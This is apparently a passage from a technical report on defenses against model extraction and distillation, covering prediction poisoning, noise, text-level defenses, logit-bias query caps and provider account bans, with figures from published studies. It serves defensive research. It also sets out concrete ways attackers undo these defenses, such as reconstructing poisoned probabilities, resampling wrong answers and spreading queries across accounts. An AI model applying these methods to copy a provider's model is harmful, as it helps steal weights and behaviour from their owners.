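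Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Prediction Poisoning*, designed a defense that returns altered probabilities y′ instead. The defender chooses them to maximize

‖ Gᵀy′/‖Gᵀy′‖ − Gᵀy/‖Gᵀy‖ ‖²

which equals 2(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between the poisoned direction and the proper one. The entries of y′ must still be probabilities that add up to 1, and the sum of their absolute differences from y must stay within a distance budget ε. The largest possible sum is 2. A variant called MAD-argmax (MAD stands for "maximizing angular deviation") also keeps the most likely class the same.

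The defender can't see the attacker's copy, so the method computes G on a stand-in network. A network with fixed random weights worked best. To find y′, the defender considers the answers that put all the probability on a single class and takes the one that turns the gradient furthest. The defender then mixes this answer with the true probabilities, giving it as much weight as the distance limit allows.

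Suppose the true probabilities for three classes are (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) and the copy still gives each class one third. For the copy's three logits alone, the correct training direction is the true probabilities minus the copy's, (0.37, −0.13, −0.23), which raises class 1 and lowers the others. Putting all the probability on class 1, 2 or 3 would turn this direction by 9, 111 or 129 degrees, so the defender picks class 3. With a distance budget of 0.6, the defender mixes one third of this poison with two thirds of the true probabilities, and the customer receives (0.47, 0.13, 0.40). The copy's training direction becomes (0.13, −0.20, 0.07), which is 58 degrees from the correct one and raises class 3 as well as class 1.

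A distance budget of 0.9 gives (0.35, 0.10, 0.55) and turns the direction of the training step by 95 degrees, so the step makes the copy slightly worse. But the customer gets the wrong top class. MAD-argmax avoids this by keeping the probability of class 3 from exceeding that of class 1, which limits the angle in this example to 69 degrees at any distance budget.

Orekondy and colleagues defended six image classifiers against four copying attacks, each using 50,000 queries. The strongest attack queried the original classifier with ordinary photographs unrelated to its training data. On handwritten digits, the defense lowered the accuracy of this attack's copy from 99.1% to 69.8% and the original's accuracy by less than one percentage point. On a dataset of 200 bird species, it lowered the copy's accuracy from 65.1% to 41.9% and the original's by about two points.

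The defense harms customers more than the defended model's accuracy shows. To bring the digit copy's accuracy below 80%, the defense had to change the probabilities by a distance of 0.95, which means moving almost half of the total probability to other classes. Random noise needed a distance of about 1.5 for the same effect. In either case, a customer who reads only the top class would notice little, but one who uses the probabilities to judge confidence would get badly wrong numbers.

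The defense also slows training more than it reverses it. In a test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the defender knew the copy's exact weights. Even so, at distance budgets that kept the original's accuracy within 10% of normal, the gradient turned by only about 25 degrees on average, which still lets training make progress.

### Later versions

*Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (2019) describes a defense that gives wrong answers to inputs unlike the model's training data. The wrong answers come from a second model trained to assign the correct class a low probability. This works against attackers who send unrelated photographs, but it should do little against those who have realistic inputs. *Black-Box Dissector* (2021) found that the defense lowered the original model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.6% to 85.1% at the strongest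 setting tested.

Gradient redirection, from *How to Steer Your Adversary* (2022), pushes the copy's gradient toward a direction the defender has chosen, rather than just away from the correct one, which makes the best distortion much easier to find. The defender scores each class by how far its gradient points in the chosen direction, then moves probability from the lowest-scoring classes to the highest-scoring one until the distance budget runs out. The paper's main result is an efficient algorithm that provably finds the best distortion.

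Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *ModelGuard*, consider an attacker who tries to estimate the original probabilities from the distorted ones before training a copy. They found that earlier poisoning methods could not effectively stop such attackers. One version of their defense, ModelGuard-W, chooses the distortion that maximizes the loss of a copy trained on the distorted outputs. *QUEEN* (2024), which proposes a rival defense, reports that ModelGuard-W beats the other version, ModelGuard-S, in most cases.

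### Undoing the poison

An attacker's simplest response is to discard the probabilities and train on the top class alone. In tests by Orekondy and colleagues without any defense, this lowered the CIFAR-10 copy's accuracy by only 0.2 points, but the bird copy's by up to 23.4. MAD-argmax leaves the top class intact, so copies trained this way against it recovered up to all of their undefended accuracy. When the defense could change the top class, a copy trained on top classes stayed nine points below its undefended accuracy. The operator therefore has to give some customers wrong answers to do lasting harm to a copy.

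An attacker can also try to estimate the original probabilities from the poisoned ones. *Neural Honeytrace* (2025) describes this as a recovery step between querying and training. One method averages the outputs for several cropped or flipped versions of the same image. Orekondy and colleagues found that this did not help against their own defense. Averaging cancels errors that point in different directions, but the poison may shift the outputs for similar images in the same direction. *QUEEN* lists two other methods. In one, the attacker trains a generative model to turn poisoned outputs back into normal ones. In the other, called partial Bayes, the attacker samples possible original outputs and uses them to estimate the true original for each response.

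The three-class example shows why recovery can work. With a distance budget of 0.6, the defense always adds 0.3 to one class and shrinks the others in proportion. An attacker who knows this and receives (0.47, 0.13, 0.40) can subtract 0.3 from each class in turn and scale the others back up. Subtracting from class 3 gives (0.70, 0.20, 0.10), the true output, and subtracting from class 1 gives (0.17, 0.21, 0.63). Class 2, at 0.13, is too small to have received 0.3. That leaves two possible originals, and the attacker could often identify the right one with even a rough copy of the model.

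### Ordinary noise on flagged accounts

The *Caliber* system adds fresh, untargeted noise to the logits for flagged accounts. Wang and colleagues tested how much of the resulting loss of accuracy carries over to a copy. Their original model, an image classifier with 100 classes, had an accuracy of 64.0%, which fell to 47.2% with noise set to preserve about 75% of it. Three copies scored 49.3%, 50.2% and 51.5% with the noise, compared with 59.7% to 61.0% without it.

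The copies did better than the noisy service they learned from, because training averaged out some of the noise. If the operator flagged a customer by mistake, that customer would therefore get worse answers than the attacker's copy gives, so the defense is acceptable only if flagging is accurate.

Wang and colleagues also trained three smaller language models on the answer scores that Qwen2.5-7B gave to 12,042 multiple-choice questions. The percentages show accuracy on separate questions.

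| Size of copy | Before copying | Copied without noise | Copied with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 44.1% | 51.1% | 46.4% |
| 1.5 billion | 59.0% | 62.1% | 58.6% |
| 3 billion | 64.2% | 67.8% | 62.9% |

For the two larger models, the noise removed the whole benefit of copying. That benefit was only three or four points without the noise, so this experiment shows little about attackers who have more to gain.

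Repeating queries overcame the noise but required up to 16 times as many queries. In a separate run with the image classifier, the copy's accuracy rose from 50.0% with one query per image to 56.9% with four and 60.4% with 16, compared with 60.5% without noise. When the noise stayed the same for each image, the copy reached only 50.3% with 16 queries per image.

The trade-off remained when the model returned only the top class. The noise changed some of the returned classes, and a copy trained on one answer per image scored 44.9%. Training on the majority answer from 64 queries per image raised the score to 56.0%.

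### Changing the text

Many language-model interfaces return no probabilities, so an operator who wants to spoil a copy has to change the text. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested nine settings of such defenses. The original was Qwen3-14B, and the copy started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The attacker sent 10,000 mathematics, programming and general prompts once each and trained the copy on the responses as received. The table gives the copy's scores with no defense and under four of the nine settings, along with the mathematics score of the original's defended answers.

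| Defense | Copy, mathematics | Copy, programming | Copy, conversation (1–10) | Original, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | 78.4% |
| heavy paraphrasing | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 72.2% |
| 30% deliberately wrong answers | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 60.0% |
| responses cut at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 68.2% |
| reasoning removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 12.6% |

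Removing the reasoning was the only defense that made a copy perform much worse, but it reduced the original's performance in mathematics even more. Jiang suggests that an attacker could still use the final answers to train a copy to produce its own reasoning. Wrong answers harm customers far more than they harm the copy, and an attacker could filter out many of them by checking the mathematics and running the code.

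Defenses that fail against an attacker this simple should also fail against a better one. But the results don't show how much copying improved the student, because Jiang compares each copy only with the copy trained on undefended responses. The student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was already capable, and if most of its 91.5% score in programming came from earlier training, no defense could have lowered that score much. The small differences in programming scores also mean little, since 2.4 points is four of the 164 problems.

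Antidistillation sampling applies the idea of gradient poisoning to text. According to the original paper, the defense uses a stand-in student model to estimate which tokens would make a student trained on them worse, then raises the probability of those tokens. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, tested it and two related defenses by using 1,000 queries to copy Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct into a 7-billion-parameter model.

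The effect depended on the attack, so a defense tested against one attack can look much stronger or weaker than it would against another. Antidistillation sampling weakened copies made with QEDKS, an attack that generates its own follow-up questions. It had little effect on SeqKD, which trains directly on the original model's responses, or on SODA, which trains the copy to prefer the original's responses to its own. DOGe, which fine-tunes the original to write text that is less useful for training, gave similarly mixed results. Rewriting the original's reasoning lowered the copies' performance more consistently, but only modestly.

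A copy's measured success also depends on the score used. In the same benchmark's undefended tests, which used Llama models, copies made with an attack called Model Leeching averaged 61.05% on six exams, almost the best result, but their responses were the least similar to the original's. Their similarity score was 0.073, compared with 0.349 for QEDKS. Model Leeching keeps only the extracted answers, not the original's wording. A defense could likewise make a copy sound less like the original without making it less capable.

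### Counting queries and prompts separately

Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, argue that the strength of a defense can be defined only for a specified attacker. They separate the query budget, which is the total number of requests, from the data budget, which is the number of different prompts the attacker has. Good prompts are hard to produce, but resending one uses only another request. Most earlier tests allowed one query per prompt, which made the two budgets equal. A complete description of the attacker also covers the interface, such as whether it returns logprobs or lets the user write the beginning of the response.

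Libon and colleagues used antidistillation sampling as their test case, with the models and training method from its first evaluation. In that evaluation, the defense lowered the student model's accuracy by about 40% when the original model lost 20%. The attacker had 5,231 grade-school mathematics problems. The researchers limited the defense to strengths at which the original model still solved at least 70% of the test problems, and then improved the attack in stages.

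The poisoned responses often contained repeated passages. Deleting these before training required no extra queries and recovered much of the lost accuracy. In the original evaluation, training on responses poisoned at higher strengths left the student worse than before, which made the responses look useless to an attacker. After the deletions, training improved the student at every strength tested.

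The attacker then sent prompts again if the response had reached a wrong answer. At the defense's three weakest settings, a query budget of twice the data budget almost completely restored the student's accuracy. Stronger settings took more queries, but they also make honest customers repeat their questions more often. Libon and colleagues therefore calculated how many attempts a customer would need to get a correct answer and gave the attacker the same number. This was nearly enough for full recovery at the stronger settings.

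In a final test, the attacker could begin every response with the word "First". Starting with a sensible word made the rest of the response less erratic and added about five percentage points to the student's accuracy. With larger query budgets, the student almost matched one trained on unpoisoned text at every poisoning strength.

The attacker must know which answers are wrong for the repeated queries to work. This is easy for mathematics problems with known solutions but much harder for essays or advice, so the defense may last longer for those tasks. The attacker can delete repetitions and choose the first word without knowing the correct answers.

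In *Let Them Steal*, Dai and Dong (2026) try to waste the attacker's query budget instead of corrupting the answers. When an account looks suspicious, their system mentions obscure or outdated topics in its responses. Automated attackers that build new questions from earlier answers then use up queries on these topics. In tests with GPT-4.1 as the original model, this lowered the copy's agreement with the original by 6.2% on average. An attacker with a fixed list of questions would ignore the references, and one who spreads queries over several sessions can delay them.

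### Cached answers in optimization services

Some services return a decision computed from hidden predictions. A video platform, for example, might multiply a list of user features x by a secret matrix P to predict the cost of showing each type of video, then choose the permitted combination with the lowest predicted cost. Elmachtoub, Lin and Liu (2026), in *Preventing Model Extraction in Contextual Linear Optimization*, show that for many such problems the decisions alone can reveal P up to a positive factor, which remains unknown because doubling every cost leaves the best decision unchanged. The attacker learns most from inputs for which a small change in the predicted costs would change the decision.

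Their defense changes answers only near these boundaries. If the predicted costs lie within an angle ε of a region where a neighboring decision would be best, the service picks at random from the best decision and its eligible neighbors. It then stores the choice and returns it whenever the same set of candidates recurs. Near-duplicate inputs usually have the same candidates and get the same stored answer, so an attacker gains little from them, unlike with repeatable noise.

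The customer's average loss is at most the product of ε, the average length of the cost vector, and the largest distance between two possible decisions. In simulations with ten features and five decision variables, attackers recovered P almost exactly when the service had no defense. With ε = 0.0015 radians (about 0.09 degrees), their error fell as they sent more queries, but at 3,000 queries, the largest number tested, it was still higher than without the defense.

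These attackers treated every answer as the truly best decision. Near a boundary between only two decisions, the same stored answer is returned everywhere within ε of the boundary, so the boundary appears to move by about ε to one side. An attacker who knows ε could try shifting each boundary back in either direction and keep the combination that best fits a single matrix. Elmachtoub and colleagues leave the study of attackers who model the defense to future work. An attacker who needs only a working copy might not correct the boundaries, since errors of 0.09 degrees would rarely change a decision.

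### Poisoned answers in a system of equations

Apart from this simulation, none of these experiments measured how well a defense protects a model's parameters. The others scored copies by their accuracy or their agreement with the original, as Orekondy and colleagues state for their own study. Wang, Yang and Ding's theoretical analysis comes closer, because one of the four learning methods it covers is polynomial regression, where a perfect fit to a polynomial model also reveals its coefficients. But no one has tested whether gradient poisoning would stop an attacker who computes a network's weights.

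There is reason to expect that poisoning would not stop an attacker who recovers weights by solving equations. This attacker does not train a copy, so there is no training gradient to misdirect, and the poison matters only as an error in the returned numbers. That error leaves some ratios between class probabilities unchanged. In the three-class example, class 1 is 3.5 times as likely as class 2 both before and after poisoning, because the defense shrinks both by the same factor. Only ratios involving class 3 change. With 1,000 classes, the basic version of the defense leaves 998 of the 999 independent logit differences exactly right in every response.

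For a linear classifier, the attacker could solve for the weights from the correct differences and discard the one that doesn't fit. If the defense often boosted the same class, that class would have few clean equations, but subtracting the known distance budget could repair many of the corrupted ones. An attacker trying to recover a language model's last layer could use the method for separating a low-rank matrix from sparse errors, because each response would have only one wrong entry. However, the poison may not be placed as randomly as that method requires. MAD-argmax can boost several classes at once, which would leave fewer clean equations.

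The attacks on deeper layers measure tiny changes in the output, and poisoning could disrupt them when the boosted class suddenly switches from one input to the next. An adaptive attacker could again use the ratios between the classes whose probabilities the defense only scales down. These attacks all require the interface to return enough classes with enough digits, so truncation or rounding could protect the weights where poisoning does not.

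Paraphrasing, by contrast, did nothing to stop copying in Jiang's tests, because a reworded solution teaches a student model just as well, but it might hinder an attacker who works out logits from the tokens the model chooses. That attacker needs to see the exact token, which a paraphraser might replace. This protection would disappear if the interface also returned the original tokens or their logprobs.

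## Query limits and interface restrictions in deployed systems

Unlike noise, poisoning and paraphrasing, a query budget does not make a model's answers worse for honest customers. To set one, an operator has to decide what to count and whose queries to add together. The evidence from deployed systems is mostly about the second decision.

### What to count

Most APIs limit how many requests a customer can make in a given interval, and most charge by the token, as Carlini and colleagues note. One long response can yield hundreds of logits, so a limit on requests alone does not account for much of what an attacker can collect. A limit on tokens would count every position in each response.

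A token limit, however, does not restrict the numbers returned with each token. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 16.6 bits, while 20 logprobs of 32 bits each, with the names of their tokens, carry up to about 1,000. A model with 70 billion 4-bit weights contains up to 280 billion bits, so by the earlier counting argument, stealing it takes at least about 17 billion tokens of plain text, or about 280 million if each comes with 20 logprobs. A research interface that returned activation vectors of 8,192 16-bit numbers would release 280 billion bits in about 2.1 million vectors.

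An attacker who sees activations could come much closer to the minimum number of queries than one who sees only text, because the inputs and outputs of a linear layer give direct equations for its weights. An operator who offers several kinds of output therefore needs a separate query limit for each, or a single limit measured in bits.

Providers can also count how often a customer repeats the same prompt. Someone copying a model's behavior wants many different prompts, whereas an attack on the last layer sends a few thousand prompts and repeats each one hundreds or thousands of times with different logit biases. Hardly any honest customer would do this, so a limit on such repetitions could stop the attack without affecting most other customers.

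### A cap on logit-bias queries per prompt

In 2024, Carlini and colleagues proposed limiting the number of queries with a logit bias for any one prompt. The operator chooses a number D and allows D/5 of these queries per prompt. Each response contains five logprobs, so nobody can learn more than D logits for that prompt.

The cap on logits per prompt leaves the attacker with too few equations to solve for the weights. Every new prompt produces a new activation vector, which adds h unknowns, where h is the hidden dimension. If h is 4,096 and the attacker learns 4,100 logits for a prompt, 4,096 of them are needed to determine the activation vector, and the other four provide information about the weights. With 4,096 logits or fewer, the attacker learns nothing about the weights from that prompt.

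Suppose the operator of this model sets D to 2,000. An attacker can send 400 biased queries per prompt and learn at most 2,000 logits. However many prompts the attacker tries, the resulting matrix has a rank of 2,000, which shows only that the hidden dimension is at least that large. If D were 8,000, the attacker could learn up to 8,000 logits per prompt, and the singular values would drop at 4,096 in plain view. D therefore has to be no larger than the true hidden dimension. (The paper describes the cap as hiding a dimension of D or smaller, which is the wrong way round.)

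The allowance also depends on what the interface returns. With 20 logprobs per response, it falls to D/20, or 100 queries in this example. The operator has to treat every position in a response as a separate prompt. Otherwise, an attacker could collect logits for the same text twice, once while the model generates it and once by submitting it as a prompt.

Even a well-designed cap might not stop every attack, because the counting argument behind it holds only if the attacker knows nothing about the activations. With a very large number of prompts, an attacker could estimate the covariance of each pair of logits, and the matrix of these covariances also has rank h. Carlini and colleagues proposed the cap without testing it, so its strength against an adaptive attacker is unknown.

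The cap has several practical drawbacks. One is that if an operator set D equal to the model's hidden dimension, h, any customer could work out h by reaching the limit. The operator therefore has to choose D without reference to h, for example by using 1,000 for every model. That would still allow 200 biased queries per prompt and would protect any model with a hidden dimension of at least 1,000.

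The operator must also store a count for every prompt sent with a logit bias. These counts can't expire while the model is in service, because an attacker can combine logits collected months apart.

Counting each account's queries separately would not be enough, because with D at 2,000 and h at 4,096, three accounts could collect up to 6,000 logits for the same prompt, which is more than h. The operator would have to pool the counts of all customers, which Carlini and colleagues warn can create significant privacy risks. For example, a customer who finds the allowance for a prompt already used up learns that other people have sent exactly that prompt. Customers who use the same common prompt would also use up one another's allowance.

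### How providers changed their interfaces

Changing the interface avoids most of the bookkeeping that query limits require. Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies about their attack before publishing it, and OpenAI and Google both modified their APIs to block it or make it more expensive. OpenAI had made a similar change in 2023, when it stopped customers from combining logprobs with the echo setting. The combination had returned logprobs for every token of the prompt as well as the response.

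Carlini and colleagues suggested letting a request use either logit bias or logprobs, but not both. They estimated that combining the two makes the attack ten times cheaper. OpenAI's solution, which kept the bias from affecting the returned logprobs, has a similar effect. Removing logit bias altogether would protect the weights better, but customers use it to constrain what a model writes and to imitate the effects of fine-tuning. Carlini and colleagues mention other settings that might leak logits, such as unrestricted control over the temperature, which sets how random the choice of tokens is, and over the number of top tokens from which the model may choose.

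The API documentation and forum replies cited earlier show that, by late 2026, several leading models from OpenAI and Google returned no logprobs, and Anthropic's OpenAI-style interface ignored requests for them. Protecting the weights may not have been the main reason, since OpenAI's restriction depends on how much the model reasons before it answers. Still, withholding logprobs rules out the cheapest attacks on the last layer.

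Providers have also begun to withhold reasoning traces, the long series of intermediate steps that many current models write out before they answer. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Gemini quickly went from showing these traces to hiding them, probably because of fear of distillation.

Tests by two companies suggest that hiding a model's reasoning traces makes copying less effective. In Anthropic's test, a copy trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%, according to 许超's report *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. OpenAI found a similar difference on coding and defensive security tasks, according to O'Shei's *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026).

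A score of 71.8% is still high, so a copier can evidently work with summaries, although the benefit depends on how well the student model did before copying. Hiding the traces protects the weights much less, because an attacker who tries to recover the weights by solving equations needs logits and can get them from one-token answers.

### What the account networks show about per-account limits

The largest published body of evidence on query budgets comes from companies that found others copying their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes the campaigns mentioned earlier, which involved more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek, all Chinese AI companies. All three campaigns copied behavior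 by collecting responses as training material, and did not recover weights.

The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each. A software developer can easily make that many in a few days, so a limit low enough to stop an average account would also have stopped many ordinary customers. However, usage per account differed widely between campaigns. Anthropic attributes hundreds of accounts to Moonshot, and if there were fewer than 1,000, they averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each. A per-account limit could therefore have restricted that campaign more than the others.

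The same average gives a rough estimate of how many accounts parameter recovery would take. The query counts for OpenAI's older models are upper bounds from Carlini and colleagues.

| Target | Queries | Accounts at 670 queries each |
|---|---|---|
| feed-forward block in a small vision transformer | 8,193 | 13 |
| hidden dimension of ada | 2 million | 3,000 |
| last layer of ada | 20 million | 30,000 |
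| last layer of babbage | 40 million | 60,000 |
| last layer of gpt-3.5-turbo (estimated) | 400 million | 600,000 |

The attack in the first row requires direct access to activations, so it cannot be carried out through a text interface, however many ordinary accounts the attacker has. For the other rows, the figure of 670 is an observation about past campaigns, not a limit that any operator enforced. An attacker whose accounts lasted longer would need fewer accounts.

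The volume of distillation queries has grown since February. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) summarizes the distillation findings, including a campaign of 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba. That is nearly four times the number of queries for recovering babbage's last layer. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* mentions a much smaller campaign against Gemini, with just over 100,000 requests.

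Organizations that can send 151 million requests could also send 40 million logit-bias queries, if the interface still returned useful outputs. Restrictions on logprobs and logit bias therefore seem to protect the last layer of current models better than any query limit.

An extraction campaign may need only a few queries from each account. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, describes an effort to extract protected reasoning, which began in early July. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI observed 16,000 matching prompts from 4,000 users on July 24 and 25, or four per user. By July 28, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the campaign, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. OpenAI attributed a core cluster of the activity to people working for Moonshot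 but published no technical evidence for this.

A usable product has to allow each customer at least four prompts in two days. At that rate, an attack with 40 million queries would need 10 million accounts if each lasted only two days. If each lasted a year, it could make 730 queries, and the attack would need only about 55,000 accounts. A model's last layer stays the same until the company replaces or retrains it, so a patient attacker can use fewer accounts by spreading the queries over a longer period. The operator therefore has to consider the model's whole time in service, which a limit that resets every day doesn't account for.

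### Which measures the companies credit

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reported early evidence of a cut of around 90 to 99% in the data that distillers harvest. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company's more exact measure, a 10- to 100-fold reduction in the number of reasoning tokens extracted.

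许超 describes several measures that Anthropic says have helped. The company restricted access to reasoning, partly by preventing API accounts created after August 31, 2026 from editing earlier context in conversations with two of its newest models. It also made Claude Sonnet 5.5's reasoning available only to the organization that made the request. A two-stage classifier, which separates suspicious requests from harmless ones, blocks attempts to make the model repeat its reasoning. Accounts that keep trying face tighter usage limits, and since September 24 they have also had to pay for blocked requests. Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack.

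Only the usage limits are query budgets in the usual sense, and they apply to accounts already under suspicion. Several of the measures took effect within weeks of one another, so it is unclear how much of the overall reduction came from the limits. Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognizes. Even a 99% cut may leave a copier with useful material. Cutting the 16 million exchanges reported in February by that much would leave 160,000, about as many as Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek.

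The defenses force some developers to update software that relied on editing the context, and the classifier blocks some honest customers' requests by mistake. Anthropic says it has also given up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of traffic from distillers. This suggests a weakness in voluntary budgets, because the operator loses money by enforcing them.

OpenAI responded to the July campaign with bans, stricter sign-up and infrastructure controls, and wider network monitoring. It also fixed the bug that had exposed protected reasoning. According to Johnson, OpenAI says that models from other companies have the same vulnerability and that it shared information through groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

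In November, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* described an approach that combines model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. The measures include classifiers that check what the model sends to outside tools, and the API discards protected reasoning if someone edits an earlier message. In OpenAI's internal tests, the success rate for extracting protected reasoning from earlier prompts fell from 54.0% with GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra, O’Shei reports. The attackers were six AI models, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news report. The drop reflects the new model and safeguards together, and human attackers with more time may find methods that the six models did not.

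新智元 reports that OpenAI also bans whole networks of linked accounts at once, sometimes thousands and sometimes tens of thousands of accounts in a week. A network of 60,000 accounts, the number in the table for babbage's last layer, is evidently realistic, but at the highest of these rates OpenAI would remove it within a few weeks.

One company's limits may send copiers to other companies, and Anthropic has urged other developers and hosting services to adopt similar defenses. In September 2026, US security agencies named six Chinese companies that they say ran large-scale campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). A proposed US law, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would direct the government to identify, punish and deter such copying. The House Foreign Affairs Committee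 passed the bill unanimously in April, according to a report from the Washington think tank CNAS (2026).

### Recognizing an attack from its queries

Bans and tighter limits depend on detecting attackers. PRADA, an early detection system that Juuti and colleagues published in 2019, measures the distance from each new image a customer submits to the nearest earlier one that the model put in the same class. These distances tend to follow a bell curve for ordinary images. Attackers at the time made many of their queries by slightly altering earlier ones, which distorted the curve. PRADA raises an alarm when a statistical test shows that the distances no longer fit the curve. It caught every earlier attack that Juuti and colleagues tried, with no false alarms.

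PRADA looks for artificial queries, so it has little to detect when an attacker sends unaltered photographs, as in the strongest copying attack that Orekondy and colleagues tested. It also examines each customer separately, and in the July campaign against OpenAI each account would have supplied only three or four distances, far too few to show the shape of their distribution. Carlini and colleagues warn that detectors of malicious queries are often vulnerable to attack, and that any defense for language models would have to improve on existing ones.

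Companies now look for connections between accounts. Anthropic identified the campaigns it reported in February from IP addresses, request metadata, shared payment methods and synchronized timing. It also noticed hundreds of accounts sending variations of the same prompt, tens of thousands of times in total. A single prompt of this kind looks harmless, so its purpose can be detected only from the combined traffic.

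The attack on a last layer should be easier to recognize than behavioral copying because it repeats the same prompts with different logit biases. Even accounts that split the work have to use the same prompts so that their results can be combined. But to detect this, the operator would have to compare prompts across all accounts, which raises the same privacy problem as the pooled cap.

Detection also produces false alarms. Anthropic says its classifier's false alarm rate is below 0.1%. At 0.1%, a customer who sent 10,000 honest requests would have about 10 blocked. An operator who tightened a customer's limits after a fixed number of blocked requests would eventually penalize every heavy user. Limits based on the share of requests blocked avoid this, but each account must send enough requests for the operator to measure that share reliably.

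### Making queries more expensive

An operator who can't tell customers apart can require a little more computation for every query. A proof-of-work scheme from 2022 does this by making customers solve computational puzzles. The paper reports that the puzzles increased the computation an attacker needed by up to 100 times and a regular user's by no more than about two times.

A factor of 100 may not amount to much money. Suppose each puzzle takes one second on a processor core that rents for 5 cents an hour. For 40 million queries, the puzzles would take about 11,000 core-hours and cost around $560. The attack on babbage's last layer cost $12 without puzzles, so they would make it nearly 50 times as expensive, but almost anyone could still afford it. With 100 cores, the attacker would finish the puzzles in under five days. An honest customer with 10,000 queries would pay about 14 cents but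 would wait an extra second for every answer.

Giving harder puzzles to customers who have learned more about the model could force an attacker to do even more computation, but only if the operator can tell which queries come from the same customer. Someone who spreads the queries over 60,000 accounts would mostly get the easy puzzles meant for new customers. A higher price per query has much the same effect as a puzzle without wasting computation. Anthropic's charge for blocked requests is more selective than either, since it falls mainly on people who try to extract reasoning.

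### Budgets for a known group of users

Most of these difficulties come from open sign-up. An operator who gives access only to a few vetted researchers knows how many people are using the system and can make them share a single query budget.

Suppose that 50 researchers share a limit of a million queries a month. Even if all 50 conspired, they would need 40 months to send 40 million queries. If anyone could sign up and each account had its own limit of a million, 40 accounts could send that many in one month. The cap on logit-bias queries per prompt is also more practical for a closed group, because the operator needs to store far fewer counts and the researchers can agree in advance to have their counts pooled.

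A shared query budget protects large models better than small ones when researchers can read and change activations. The curvature attack took 8,193 queries on a block with activation vectors of 64 numbers, so a monthly budget of a million queries would be enough to run it more than 100 times. On a block with vectors of 4,096 numbers, the attack would need about 34 million queries, or the group's entire budget for 34 months. Someone who could read a linear layer's inputs and outputs directly could solve for its weights with only a few thousand queries, so the operator would have to limit which activations researchers can see as well as how many.

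RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* recommends that AI companies give fewer people access to the weights and harden model interfaces against weight extraction. The report mainly concerns theft by employees and hackers, but a research interface that exposes activations needs similar precautions.

The vetting has to be thorough. Anthropic reported in February that educational accounts, security research programs and startup organizations were the most commonly exploited routes for setting up fraudulent accounts, and it has strengthened verification for all of them. A research program with lax admission has the same problem as open sign-up, and its members may also see more sensitive outputs. If members share a query budget, neither a fraudulent member nor someone who steals a researcher's login can increase the total number of queries.

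## What the restrictions cost interpretability and evaluation research

Researchers need many of the same outputs as attackers. How much a defense hinders their work depends on which outputs their methods use. Evaluators, who test what a model can do and how it behaves, use the first four methods in this table. Interpretability researchers, who study how a model works inside, use the other four.

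| Method | What the researcher does | Outputs needed | What harms it most |
|---|---|---|---|
| multiple-choice scoring | compares the logprobs of the answer letters | a few logprobs | noise |
| calibration | checks whether answers with a probability of 80% are right 80% of the time | accurate probabilities | prediction poisoning, noise |
| perplexity | averages how well the model predicts each token of a given text | the logprob of every token in the text | top-k truncation |
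| change detection | sends the same prompts at intervals and compares the responses | a few logprobs | removal of logprobs |
| linear probe | trains a simple classifier to read a property, such as whether a statement is true, from activations | thousands of activation vectors | withholding activations |
| sparse autoencoder | trains a network to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary | millions of activation vectors or more | withholding activations, query budgets |
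| activation patching | copies an activation from one run into another and measures how the output changes | control over activations, precise logits | withholding activations, noise, rounding |
| gradient attribution | calculates how strongly an output responds to each input or internal value | gradients | withholding gradients |

An interface that returns only text rules out the last four methods. Evaluators can still use some of the others, but more slowly, by sampling many responses and counting.

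### Tests that use probabilities

Suppose an operator adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to every logprob, and a model's preferred answer on a multiple-choice question leads the runner-up by 1. The noise reverses their order in 8% of queries. If the gap were the same on every question, a model that answers 60% correctly would lose 4.7 points and gain back only about 1 point from wrong answers that the noise corrected. Its score would fall to 56.3%, and a longer test would not fix this, because the noise lowers the score more than it raises it. Noise lowered Mistral-7B's MMLU scores in the same way.

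Sending each question 16 times and averaging the logprobs would remove nearly all of these reversals, but it would take about 225,000 queries for the 14,042 questions in MMLU. Averaging does not help if the noise is the same each time a question is sent. An evaluator can get different noise by reordering the answer options, but the order often affects the model's output too, which adds another source of error.

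Leading models now usually reason before they answer, and evaluators grade the text the models write, so withholding logprobs does little harm to these tests. It does more harm to research on how close a model came to giving a different answer.

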